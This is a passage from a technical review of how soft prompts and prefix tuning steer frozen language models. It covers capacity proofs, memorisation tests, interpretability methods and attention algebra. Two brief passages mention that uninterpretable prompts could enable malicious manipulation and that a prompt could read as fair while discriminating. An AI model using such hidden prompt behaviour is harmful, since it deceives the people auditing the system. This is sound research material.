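The term in x² is the same for every stored point, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The remaining terms form a straight line in x, with a slope and a constant that depend on the stored point. The score that attention gives a prompt vector is also a straight line in x, so each prompt vector needs only the right slope, the right constant and the right value to pass on. For the example above, these are as follows.

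| Stored point | Slope | Constant | Value passed on | Score at x = 0.5 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1065 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.7870 |
| 1 | 16 | −8 | 1 | 0 | 0.1065 |

A prompt vector with 256 numbers gives three equations in 256 unknowns. These have a solution unless the model's weights make the equations depend on one another, which has probability zero for random weights. The model also attends to the input, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Hsu and Lai make this term negligible by raising the scores of all the prompt vectors by the same amount, which requires larger vectors.

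In this model, everything specific to squaring comes from the prompt. The weights supply multiplication, exponentials and averaging, operations that any attention layer can perform before training. Hsu and Lai conclude that "pretraining is optional" for this kind of approximation. Their proof therefore refutes any general claim that a prompt can only make a frozen model do what it learned in pretraining.

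However, the prompt installs a set of examples, not the rule for squaring. If x is 2, nearly all the weight goes to the stored point at 1, so the model returns about 1 instead of 4. Someone who tested it only between 0 and 1 could easily miss this.

Storing examples also becomes expensive when inputs vary in many ways. With n prompt vectors, the average squared error falls roughly in proportion to

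$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

where d is the number of dimensions in which the input can vary. For a function with α = 1 on the surface of a sphere, d is 2, and halving the error takes four times as many vectors. With ten dimensions it takes 64 times as many.

This mechanism cannot explain the strongest results with very short prompts, such as the largest T5 doing well on some tasks with a single trained vector. In Hsu and Lai's construction, a single vector stores a single example, so the model would give almost the same answer to every question. They leave open whether fewer vectors would be enough. A deeper network might extract more information from each vector, as Petrov and colleagues' lookup table does.

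Hsu and Lai tested their construction on a smooth function on a sphere, with random noise added to the stored values. The model's error was almost identical to that of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. They also trained prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, and the steps before and after attention had a simple fixed form, the trained prompts did slightly better than the constructed ones. So gradient descent can sometimes find a prompt that supplies the solution. When every weight was random, training produced no useful prompts. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to the very large attention scores that their random weights produce, which gradient descent cannot handle.

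They also report that Wang and Lin observed in 2025 that randomly initialised transformers can memorise finite datasets through prompt tuning.

### Coin predictors without pretraining

Genewein and colleagues provide further evidence that training can find such prompts. They took the one-layer transformer from their coin-flip experiments, left its weights at their random starting values, and trained soft prompts of six vectors on sequences of 50 flips. One target was coins with random biases, for which Laplace's rule is ideal, and the other was the mixture of two coins.

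With a soft prompt, the untrained transformer came close to the ideal predictor on both targets but did not match it. The right forecast for each target depends on the flips so far, so the prompt cannot store a constant answer, and the network has to combine the prompt with its input. Genewein and colleagues infer that fairly complex prediction methods are "easily available in the untrained net".

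The structure of attention may explain part of this. If an untrained layer spreads its attention fairly evenly over the flips, its output reflects the proportion of heads. Laplace's rule is the proportion of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and prompt vectors could serve as these two extra flips. Genewein and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, which has no attention. The pretrained LSTM had responded to soft prompts much as the transformer did.

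The size of the soft-prompt vectors mattered more than how many there were. Each vector had 128 numbers. Prefixes with only two numbers per position, one for heads and one for tails, did not work on the untrained transformer. Increasing the soft prompt from six vectors to 25 made little difference.

Genewein and colleagues trained the prompts on sequences of 50 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 200. Predictions deteriorated rapidly after the fiftieth flip. By contrast, the pretrained transformer with a prompt for a single coin was only slightly worse by 200 flips. The comparison is loose because a single coin is an easier task, but it suggests that the other prompts had fitted the network to sequences of 50 flips without giving it a rule that works at any length.

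Coin flips are an unusually easy case because there are two tokens and the solution depends only on counts. An untrained network has learned no vocabulary or grammar, and nobody has shown that a soft prompt could make one answer BoolQ questions.

### How much a prompt can hold

Meyer and colleagues prove two limits that apply to any transformer, whatever its weights. First, the number of input-output pairs that a model can reliably memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Hsu and Lai's construction achieves this rate, using one vector per example. Second, if the prompt vectors cannot exceed a fixed size, the model can memorise only a limited number of pairs, however long the prompt is. Beyond that number, the share of possible answer sets that some prompt can produce shrinks exponentially as pairs are added.

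The ceiling exists because attention takes averages. Each vector in a very long prompt contributes little, so the prompt's effect depends on the overall mix of vectors. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat a long prompt as a distribution. If the vectors have a limited size, only a limited number of mixes differ enough to change the model's answers noticeably.

This does not contradict Hsu and Lai, who let the prompt vectors grow. On the surface of a sphere, their bound on the size of each vector rises with the square root of the number of stored examples. Real computers store numbers with limited range and precision, so a prompt cannot grow like this indefinitely.

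Wang and colleagues found a much smaller task that no prompt of any length can solve. Their dataset has two inputs of two tokens each. The second token is the same in both inputs, but the required outputs at that position differ. In a single layer, the output at the shared token combines contributions from the other token and the prompt. The prompt's contribution points in the same direction for both inputs, because it depends only on the prompt and the shared token. Wang and colleagues chose outputs that would require this contribution to point in two different directions. In Hsu and Lai's model, each input is a single point, so two different inputs never share a token and the conflict does not arise.

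The result applies to a single layer, under conditions on the weights that Wang and colleagues consider mild. In a deeper model, the earlier layers can give the shared token different activations in the two inputs, so a prompt may be able to treat it differently in each. They also prove that, in a single-layer model, memorising n examples with a prompt takes a number of trained values at least proportional to n, and that a number proportional to n is enough for LoRA.

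### What text prompts can express

Written prompts can carry much less information than trained ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each position in a written prompt holds at most 15 bits, while a trained vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the effects of restricting prompts to real tokens.

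They prove that for some sets of questions, every transformer has some set of answers that no text prompt of reasonable length can make it give accurately. A length is reasonable here if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the answers. Their result is compatible with the theorems about soft prompts, because those allow vectors that match no token or use specially constructed transformers.

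Short prompts have different problems from long ones. A prompt much shorter than the answer affects the beginning of the answer but has less and less influence as the answer gets longer. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens but about 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so most answers have no prompt of their own. Nearly all of those answers are gibberish, though, so this matters less than it may seem.

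A prompt much longer than the question and answer has the opposite problem. It takes up so much of the model's attention that the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues show this only for certain transformers and tasks.

A good text prompt may be hard to find even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. In their proof, they construct transformers for which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. The result holds even for a single question and answer. Real models may be easier to search than these worst cases, but a failed search is weak evidence that no good text prompt exists.

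Yu and colleagues also derive how many examples are enough to guarantee that a text prompt will work about as well on new questions as on the examples used to choose it. The number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, about 176,000 examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a 20-token prompt's success rate on new questions will be within 10 percentage points of its rate on the examples. People evidently find useful prompts with far fewer, so this worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to typical prompts. But they also construct cases in which a prompt that is long compared with the number of examples works on those examples and fails on almost everything else.

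### How much trained prompts memorise

In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much models retain of their tuning examples. They used membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which is usually lower for a memorised text than for a new one. The score is the probability that the test rates a random training example as more familiar than a random new one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

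They tuned LLaMA2-7B on three datasets: WebNLG, for turning facts into sentences; Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles; and XSum, for summarising news. The table gives the scores for the loss test. The numbers of trained values follow from the reported settings and the model's size.

| Method | Values trained | WebNLG | Wikitext | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 33 thousand | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
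| Prefix tuning | 1.3 million | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| LoRA | 8.4 million | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Retraining the output layer only | 131 million | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

With prompt tuning, the model showed little or no sign of memorising its training examples. It still predicted new text slightly better than with LoRA on Wikitext and XSum, though slightly worse on WebNLG. If these soft prompts had worked by storing examples, as in Hsu and Lai's construction, the test should have detected more memorised examples.

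However, the prompts had very little room to store training examples. Each prompt consisted of eight vectors, which is less than one trained value for each of WebNLG's 35,426 training examples. The methods that memorised more also trained far more values, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the number of trained values made the difference. A fairer test would give a soft prompt and LoRA the same number of trained values and a dataset small enough for either to memorise.

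Hou and colleagues also report a single learning rate for all methods, the same one Belanec and colleagues used. It is very low for soft prompts, so these prompts may not have moved far from their starting values. Changing the weights also doesn't always lead to memorisation. On Wikitext, LoRA scored between 0.48 and 0.49 on all five smaller models that Hou and colleagues tried, no higher than prompt tuning.

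Membership inference is also a poor test for installed rules. A soft prompt that encoded the formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius would supply the solution to every conversion question. But the model would do equally well on conversions seen in training and on new ones, so membership inference would find no sign of memorisation.

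## The case that a learned prompt finds a shortcut

If a crude cue predicts the right answer, gradient descent may produce a soft prompt that makes the model follow the cue. SNLI, a dataset for testing inference, has such cues. Each example consists of two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and they often used a negation when asked for a contradiction. A model can therefore get many examples right by looking for words like "nobody", without comparing the sentences.

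Critics of soft prompts also suspect that the trained vectors work as odd inputs, which never occurred in pretraining and which the model responds to in unexpected ways. An odd input is not necessarily a shortcut, since it may trigger a real skill in an unusual way. More of the evidence from examining prompts concerns odd inputs than shortcuts.

### Prompts that read as something else

In pretraining, a language model sees only the embeddings of real tokens. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that the model never learns about the space between them, so its responses there may be erratic. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that reading a soft prompt as text may be misleading, and that uninterpretable prompts could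 expose deployed models to malicious manipulation. The location of the vectors does not establish how the model solves the task.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, had already found that a prompt can solve one task while its nearest words describe another. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and added a penalty that kept each prompt P close to a chosen text t:

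$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here ℓ(P) is the usual loss on the task, E(t) stands for the embeddings of the text, L is the text's length in tokens, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, with γ set to 0.01. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large text collection. The table compares prompts trained with the penalty to prompts of the same length trained without it. The last column shows how closely the prompt's nearest words matched the chosen text.

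| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy near unrelated text | Word overlap with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one of the prompts, the model sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. With another, the model rated films about as well as it did with an unconstrained prompt, although the nearest words were computer code for keeping a number within a range. Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that described the task correctly. Prompts close to these descriptions lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.5% for prompts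 close to unrelated texts.

They explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, so a prompt's vectors can change while the text it reads as stays the same. Later layers can then turn small differences between vectors into large differences in output. Larger models, which have more layers, also lost less accuracy. On the two-rating film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% and the largest lost 0.2%.

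Khashabi and colleagues deliberately looked for misleading prompts by adding a penalty that pulled each prompt toward an unrelated text. Ordinary training has no such penalty. Their prompts may also have made GPT-2 do exactly what the task required, such as recognising a sports story as sports. They do refute the assumption that a prompt's nearest words must describe what it does. They give the example of a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants. The nearest words could describe a fair procedure while the prompt discriminates against a minority.

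However, a prompt's nearest words are sometimes informative. The text chosen for one prompt for the five film ratings ended in "passive sheep", but the trained prompt's nearest words ended in "terrible sheep". It scored 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for a version that matched the text exactly. "Terrible" is a natural name for the lowest rating, which fits Lester and colleagues' finding that the names of the answer categories appear among a prompt's nearest words.

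### Turning a cat into a vase

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, found a similar effect in models that handle images. They used an image generator (Stable Diffusion 2.1), an object detector and an image classifier. For each of 40 visual concepts, such as a vase or an umbrella, they trained the embedding of a new word on eight images. Each embedding started as that of an ordinary word, the anchor, and could move only a limited distance from it. They used ten anchors and four distance limits for each concept and model, which gave 4,800 trained embeddings.

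The limits were fractions of the distance between the anchor and the nearest other word. An embedding that has moved less than half that distance is still closer to the anchor than to any other word. A limit of half that distance was enough for the best performance, and it made little difference whether the anchor was related to the concept. One embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

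The change happened late in the text encoder, the part of the model that processes text. The researchers started an embedding at "strawberry" and trained it to produce a sombrero. Stable Diffusion still drew strawberries when they used only the encoder's early layers, and the sombrero appeared once they included the final layers.

To test whether the trained embeddings would work in other models, Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map between each pair of models, using more than 40,000 shared words. The embeddings of ordinary words, even words left out of the fitting, worked nearly as well when mapped into another model, but the trained embeddings lost much of their performance. Trabucco and colleagues therefore compare the trained embeddings to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input, calculated to make a network respond in a chosen way.

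The comparison describes how the embeddings work, but it does not make the result a shortcut, because the model drew a vase as the task required. These models could also handle many of the concepts when given their ordinary names, so the trained embeddings often triggered a skill the models already had. The failure to transfer is also partly due to the map. The researchers fitted it to ordinary words, so it may lose the small differences that the trained embeddings depend on.

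### Descriptions drawn from the model

Looking up the words nearest to each prompt vector treats the vectors separately and ignores what the model does with them. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) instead uses the model itself to describe the prompt, through a three-step method called InSPEcT.

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations from one layer.
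2. Start a second run on a text that lists a few other tasks with their answer categories, followed by a row of placeholders.
3. Replace the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones, and let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should write a task description when it continues from that prompt. It often did. LLaMA2-7B-Chat produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative" from a 14-vector prompt for film reviews. More accurate prompts generally led to better descriptions.

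Ramati and colleagues then used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts. They trained ten prompts of 14 vectors on SNLI and saved them at several points. They also changed the text of the second run to ask which features the prompt used for each answer. Earlier research had listed words that appear misleadingly often with one answer. These words became more frequent in the descriptions early in training, while random words and generally common words became less frequent.

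They also checked whether the model's answers showed the same bias. For example, "outside" is more common in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. If this is the right answer for 65% of the pairs containing the word but the model gives it for 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. When a description contained one of the listed words, the model was generally biased toward the matching answer. When it did not, the average bias was about zero. The p-value for the difference was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, though this probably overstates the certainty because the comparisons come from repeated measurements of only ten prompts.

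Of the studies that examine prompts directly, this one has the best evidence of a shortcut, because it connects a known cue to the model's answers. But it does not show how much of the score depends on the cue. A model that labels 70% of pairs "follows" instead of 65% may still be comparing the sentences in most cases. The result is also a correlation. Ramati and colleagues suggest editing the descriptions, converting them back into prompts and measuring the effect, which would test whether the features they name drive the answers.

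InSPEcT also found a possible case of a prompt solving an easier task. On film reviews with five ratings, accuracy was only 50% to 60%, and the descriptions often mentioned just "good", "bad" and "neutral". With these prompts, the model labelled 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews "bad" and 43.1% "terrible". It was apparently recognising negative reviews without reliably distinguishing how negative they were. It still used "terrible" often, so it was not just sorting reviews into three groups.

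A good description of a soft prompt can perform much worse than the prompt itself. On news topics, a soft prompt scored 95%. When Ramati and colleagues used its description as a written prompt instead, the description scored 8.4%. Random guessing among the four topics would score 25%, so the model was probably not answering with the category names.

### Training a translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that InSPEcT produces nonsense for most choices of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 layer combinations to search. They instead trained a copy of that model to translate soft prompts into text. For the main version, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each of 539 language tasks and used the tasks' official instructions as the correct translations.

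They then translated soft prompts for tasks that the translator had not seen and gave the translations to the original model as written prompts. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the right answer's wording appears in the output in the same order. The soft prompts scored about 0.7. The translations scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score, and InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%.

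The 32% does not mean that the translator missed two thirds of what the prompts contained, because even the official instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A soft prompt can probably get the model to answer in the expected wording, which an instruction without examples often fails to do. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, and 25% did at least as well as the official instruction. Some translations were fluent but completely wrong, such as one that described the film-rating task as sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information.

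The training method makes the translator unsuitable for finding shortcuts. If a soft prompt for SNLI worked entirely by making the model look for negations, Kongsomjit and colleagues would still define its correct translation as an instruction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An accurate translation from the current translator is therefore no evidence against a shortcut. They acknowledge that it learns what a task is, not how the model solves it, and propose training a future version on tasks made up of smaller steps so that it could describe the steps.

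### A constant for the whole dataset

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies a picture by converting it and each category name into vectors and choosing the name whose vector best matches the picture's. In *Understanding the Multi-modal Prompts of the Pre-trained Vision-Language Model*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied what trained prompts change in this process. They used eleven datasets, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images, with 16 labelled pictures per category. As in prefix tuning, they trained vectors at every layer, for both the pictures and the category names.

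CLIP divides a picture into patches. In simplified form, an attention step updates the vector $x_i$ for one patch like this:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j+\sum_k b_{ik}\,p_k$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much the patch takes from other parts of the picture, and the weights $b_{ik}$ determine how much it takes from the prompt vectors $p_k$. A prompt could therefore help by changing $a_{ij}$ so that the patch takes more from the object and less from the background. It could also help through the last term, by adding information that is the same for the whole dataset.

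Ma and colleagues found mainly the second effect. The prompts hardly changed which patches the model attended to, but they contributed a lot directly to the final match. CLIP's text encoder normally gives most of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the category. The trained prompts took over part of that attention, while attention to the category name stayed the same.

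To test this explanation, the researchers removed the prompts and instead added a trained vector to every position after each layer. With 16 pictures per category, this "bias tuning" scored 79.5% and prompts scored 77.8%. With four, the scores were 72.4% and 71.7%. So adding a constant is enough to produce the improvement. The prompts may still do more than that, because the weights $b_{ik}$ vary with the patch. The result also may not extend to language models, since Wang, Chen and colleagues found that prefix tuning changed attention patterns considerably in LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

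Ma and colleagues call the effect a "dataset bias", which can be misleading. A bias in a neural network is a number or vector added regardless of the input, and it need not be a spurious cue like the negations in SNLI. A constant that conveys "these are all satellite images" would be selection, because it would help CLIP apply what it knows about satellite images, whereas one that favours the most common answer, as some prompts on untrained models do, would be a shortcut. Telling these apart would require pictures of the same categories from a different source.

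### Why an odd prompt may still select a real skill

Someone who thinks prompts select existing abilities can accept most of these findings. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise. The words nearest to that prompt include "London" and unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, and none is a close match. Any chat model can write a short answer, so a prompt can be unreadable and still select an ordinary skill. A prompt that works on only one model may also select a real skill, just as the examiner's coded card could mean "Fahrenheit to Celsius" to one candidate and be useless to any other.

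Prompts do sometimes transfer between tasks. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested soft prompts trained on 17 tasks of six types, such as sentiment, inference and summarising. A prompt for one task generally worked well on others of the same type without more training, and sometimes it worked better than a prompt trained on the new task. On tasks of other types, it usually did no better than random vectors. One would expect this pattern if each prompt selected a skill that several tasks share.

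But a shared cue could produce the same pattern. Crowd workers wrote some of the sentences in both SNLI and MNLI, another inference dataset, to fit a given answer, so a prompt that relies on negations could work on both. Transfer is better evidence of a real skill when the two datasets were built differently.

Su and colleagues also moved prompts from RoBERTa-Large, which has 330 million weights, to a T5 model with 11 billion. They trained a two-layer network on MNLI alone to convert the prompts, then tried it on prompts for other tasks.

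| Task | Prompt trained on T5 | Prompt converted from RoBERTa | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 93.4% | 88.2% | 31.9% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 95.2% | 82.7% | 49.3% |
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 96.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

The results for SNLI and QNLI suggest that prompts for different models can have something in common. But a converter that ignored its input and always produced a good MNLI prompt for T5 could give much the same results, since that prompt would work on similar tasks and fail on film reviews.

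Su and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would transfer. They compared prompts by the similarity of their vectors and by how many of the same neurons they activated in the model's last three layers. Shared neurons predicted transfer slightly better. On RoBERTa, their rank correlation with transfer was 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the best vector measure. On T5, the figures were 0.37 and 0.34. Su and colleagues conclude that prompts work by stimulating abilities inside the model. The differences are too small to prove this, but they are consistent with Khashabi and colleagues' finding that a prompt's position in embedding space is a poor predictor of what it does.

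*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) accepts Bailey and colleagues' criticism that soft prompts exploit the model. It aims to find out what a model can be made to do, so it tries to use every available means of influencing the model. This is a good answer to the complaint about odd inputs, but it does not help with shortcuts, because a prompt that exploits a cue in the test reveals little about the ability being tested.

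### What would mark a shortcut

The most direct test is to make the cue uninformative. Suppose the rule "negation means contradiction" is right for 80% of the SNLI pairs with a negation in the second sentence. If researchers rewrite the pairs so that negations are equally common with all three answers, the rule will be right for only a third of the pairs with a negation. A model that compares the sentences should do about as well as before.

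The rewritten pairs may be harder, so the researchers also need to test the same model with a written instruction. If the soft prompt beats the instruction by 20 points on the original pairs but by only 5 on the rewritten ones, most of its advantage came from the cue. A 20-point lead on both sets would mean that the cue does not explain the advantage.

Researchers could also hide the first sentence. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, so a score well above chance, which is a third, would have to come from cues in the second sentence. But this would only show that the prompt lets the model use such cues when it has nothing else. The model might rely on those cues much less when it can see both sentences.

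These tests work only for cues that researchers have thought of. Ramati and colleagues could look for biased words in SNLI because others had already listed them. A description from InSPEcT might suggest new cues to test, but it cannot confirm them. Removing cues would also not expose gains that involve no cue in the questions, such as those from chess prompts that mainly improve how a model formats its moves.

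## Whether a prompt can change what a frozen model computes

The selection view relies on the fact that, within one layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the input tokens. This limit is exact, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra. Researchers disagree about how much it restricts a model with dozens of layers.

### One attention step with a prefix

Suppose an attention step is updating position i. If $s_{ij}$ is the score it gives position j, the attention weight after softmax is

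$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r}e^{s_{ir}}}$$

Now add a prefix of one vector with score $s_{i0}$. The queries and keys of the real input are the same as before, so the numerator does not change. The denominator gains one term:

$$A'_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_{r}e^{s_{ir}}}=(1-\lambda_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The attention weights on the real input all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

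The output is the weighted sum of the values. If $t_i$ is the output without the prefix and $v_0$ is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

$$t'_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i+\lambda_i\,v_0$$

The table works through a case with three real tokens, whose values are single numbers.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Prefix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the score | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | |
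| Value | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | |
| Weight without the prefix | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | 0.6 |
| Weight with the prefix | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.3 |

The prefix takes half the attention, so the output moves halfway from 0.6 to 4. Token 1 still gets 3.5 times as much weight as token 2.

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula for the output to compare prefixes with adapters. An adapter adds its correction in full, whereas a prefix mixes its correction with the original output. Petrov and colleagues drew the conclusion about relative attention and checked it in the first layer of LLaMA. In the attention head they examined, adding a prefix did not change the weights on the real tokens once those weights were rescaled to add up to one. The head's outputs also matched the formula.

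Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves. If it reversed the weights in the example to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the output would be −0.6. A prefix with a value of −1.8 and half the attention would also produce −0.6. But suppose a second input has the same queries and keys but the values −1, 0 and 1. Its original output is −0.6, and reversing the weights gives 0.6. No single prefix vector can match fine-tuning on both inputs, because the new output always lies between the original output and the prefix's value. Matching it on the first input requires a prefix value of −0.6 or less, and matching it on the second requires 0.6 or more.

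### A shift in a fixed direction

A one-vector prefix contributes the same value vector for every input and position. The input affects only the prefix's share of attention, which determines how far the output moves toward that vector. Petrov and colleagues therefore describe the prefix's effect as a bias in a constant direction.

A longer prefix can change the output in more ways. It moves the output toward a weighted average of its value vectors, and the weights can depend on the input. A prefix of ten vectors could in principle shift the output in ten independent directions.

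Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions, then measured how the last input token divided its attention among the ten vectors. In the first layer, the division was nearly the same for every input, so the prefix effectively added one fixed vector. But in the third layer, the attention to three of the ten varied considerably from input to input. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model with a 500-vector soft prompt, most of the attention went to about twenty of the vectors.

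Petrov and colleagues suggest that the vectors have two conflicting roles. The frozen model computes both a key and a value from each vector, so the same numbers must determine both how much attention the vector receives and the direction of the shift.

Taking attention away from the input is not necessarily harmful. gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, includes a trained score in its softmax that has no value vector. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* found that this score takes 13% to 70% of the attention in every layer. If it took half in the example above, the output would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. But gpt-oss's other weights were trained with this score in place, whereas a prefix is added after the model is trained.

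### What happens in later layers

The proof assumes that the real tokens enter the layer with the same vectors as before. With a prefix, this is true in the lowest layer if the prefix does not change the tokens' position information. The assumption fails in higher layers, because the shifted outputs from the layers below produce new queries, keys and values.

Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect on a second attention step that acts directly on the output of the first, with no feed-forward step between them. Let μ be the value vector of the first layer's prefix, and H the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the second layer's score for positions i and j is

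$$
\begin{aligned}
t_i'^{\top}Ht'_j={}&\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu\\
&+(1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,t_i^{\top}H\mu\\
&+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j\\
&+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose first that the prefix takes the same share of attention at every position. The terms on the first two lines are then equal for all j, so they cancel in the softmax. The term on the third line raises or lowers the score of token j by the same amount no matter which position attends to it. The last line is the original score, scaled down.

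The third line is enough to change relative attention. Suppose position A originally gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first layer's prefix takes half the attention everywhere. The original scores shrink to a quarter. If the third line adds 2 to the score of token 3, A's weights become 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72, so the token that A attended to least now gets the most attention.

However, the same boost applies to every other position. Suppose that position B originally has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the task requires A to attend mainly to token 3 and B mainly to token 1. Any boost to token 3 that is large enough for A also moves B further from token 1. Fine-tuning can solve this by replacing H with H + ΔH, which adds

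$$t_i^{\top}\,\Delta H\,t_j$$

to the score. This term depends jointly on the attending position and the token it attends to, so it can favour A's pairing with token 3 and B's pairing with token 1. A prefix can scale the original joint term, but only a change to the weights can alter the matrix inside it.

This comparison somewhat understates what a prefix can do. Petrov and colleagues describe the term on the second line as depending only on the attending position, but it also contains $\lambda_j$, the prefix's share of attention at position j. If that share varies between tokens, the term no longer cancels, which gives the prefix a limited way to favour particular pairs. Feed-forward steps and further layers add more possibilities.

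Petrov and colleagues still expect prefixes to learn inefficiently in deep models. In each attention step, a trained vector interacts with each input only through a single score, and the model uses only frozen weights to mix inputs directly with each other. This may plausibly explain why their counting experiment failed, but it doesn't prove it.

### Attention patterns in larger models

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, a later version of *Prefix-Tuning+*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They trained a prefix on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 28 categories, and plotted the model's attention for one comment and one banking query. They removed the attention weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest to sum to one. The resulting patterns differed markedly from the original model's.

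This is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' check on LLaMA, which examined the first layer, where the ratios cannot change. Wang and colleagues examined the last layer, whose inputs have already passed through many altered layers.

Wang and colleagues also compared the activations in the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after tuning. They used centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two sets of activations have the same structure.

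| Method | Similarity to the original model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.998 |
| Prefix of 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix of 32 vectors | 0.824 |
| Prefix of 64 vectors | 0.796 |

They treat these figures as a close approximation of changes in attention. But a prefix can change the activations without changing any ratio, as in the example where the output rose from 0.6 to 2.3. The direct evidence of changed attention patterns therefore comes from the displays, which cover very few inputs.

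It is also unclear whether the changed attention patterns helped. After prefix tuning on GoEmotions, LLaMA2 scored 5.6%, compared with 36.2% for LoRA and about 3.6% for guessing. The prefix may have just disrupted the model. Measuring attention with an untrained prefix would show how much of the change came from training. These results show that a prefix can alter attention in a deep model, but not that training can find a prefix that alters it usefully.

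Wang and colleagues blame the poor results on competition between the prefix and the input within the softmax. If all attention scores were equal, a prefix of 32 vectors would take half the attention from an input of 32 tokens, but only about 3% from an input of 992. Training can raise the prefix's attention scores, but this also takes more attention away from short inputs.

They tested this explanation by moving the trained part outside the softmax. Their replacement leaves the attention output $t_i$ intact and adds a correction computed from the query $q_i$:

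$$t'_i=t_i+\phi(q_i)^{\top}M$$

M is a trained matrix and φ is a fixed function. LLaMA2 then scored 45.2% on GoEmotions. On questions about dates, it scored 71.2%, compared with 67.4% for LoRA and 21.3% for the ordinary prefix.

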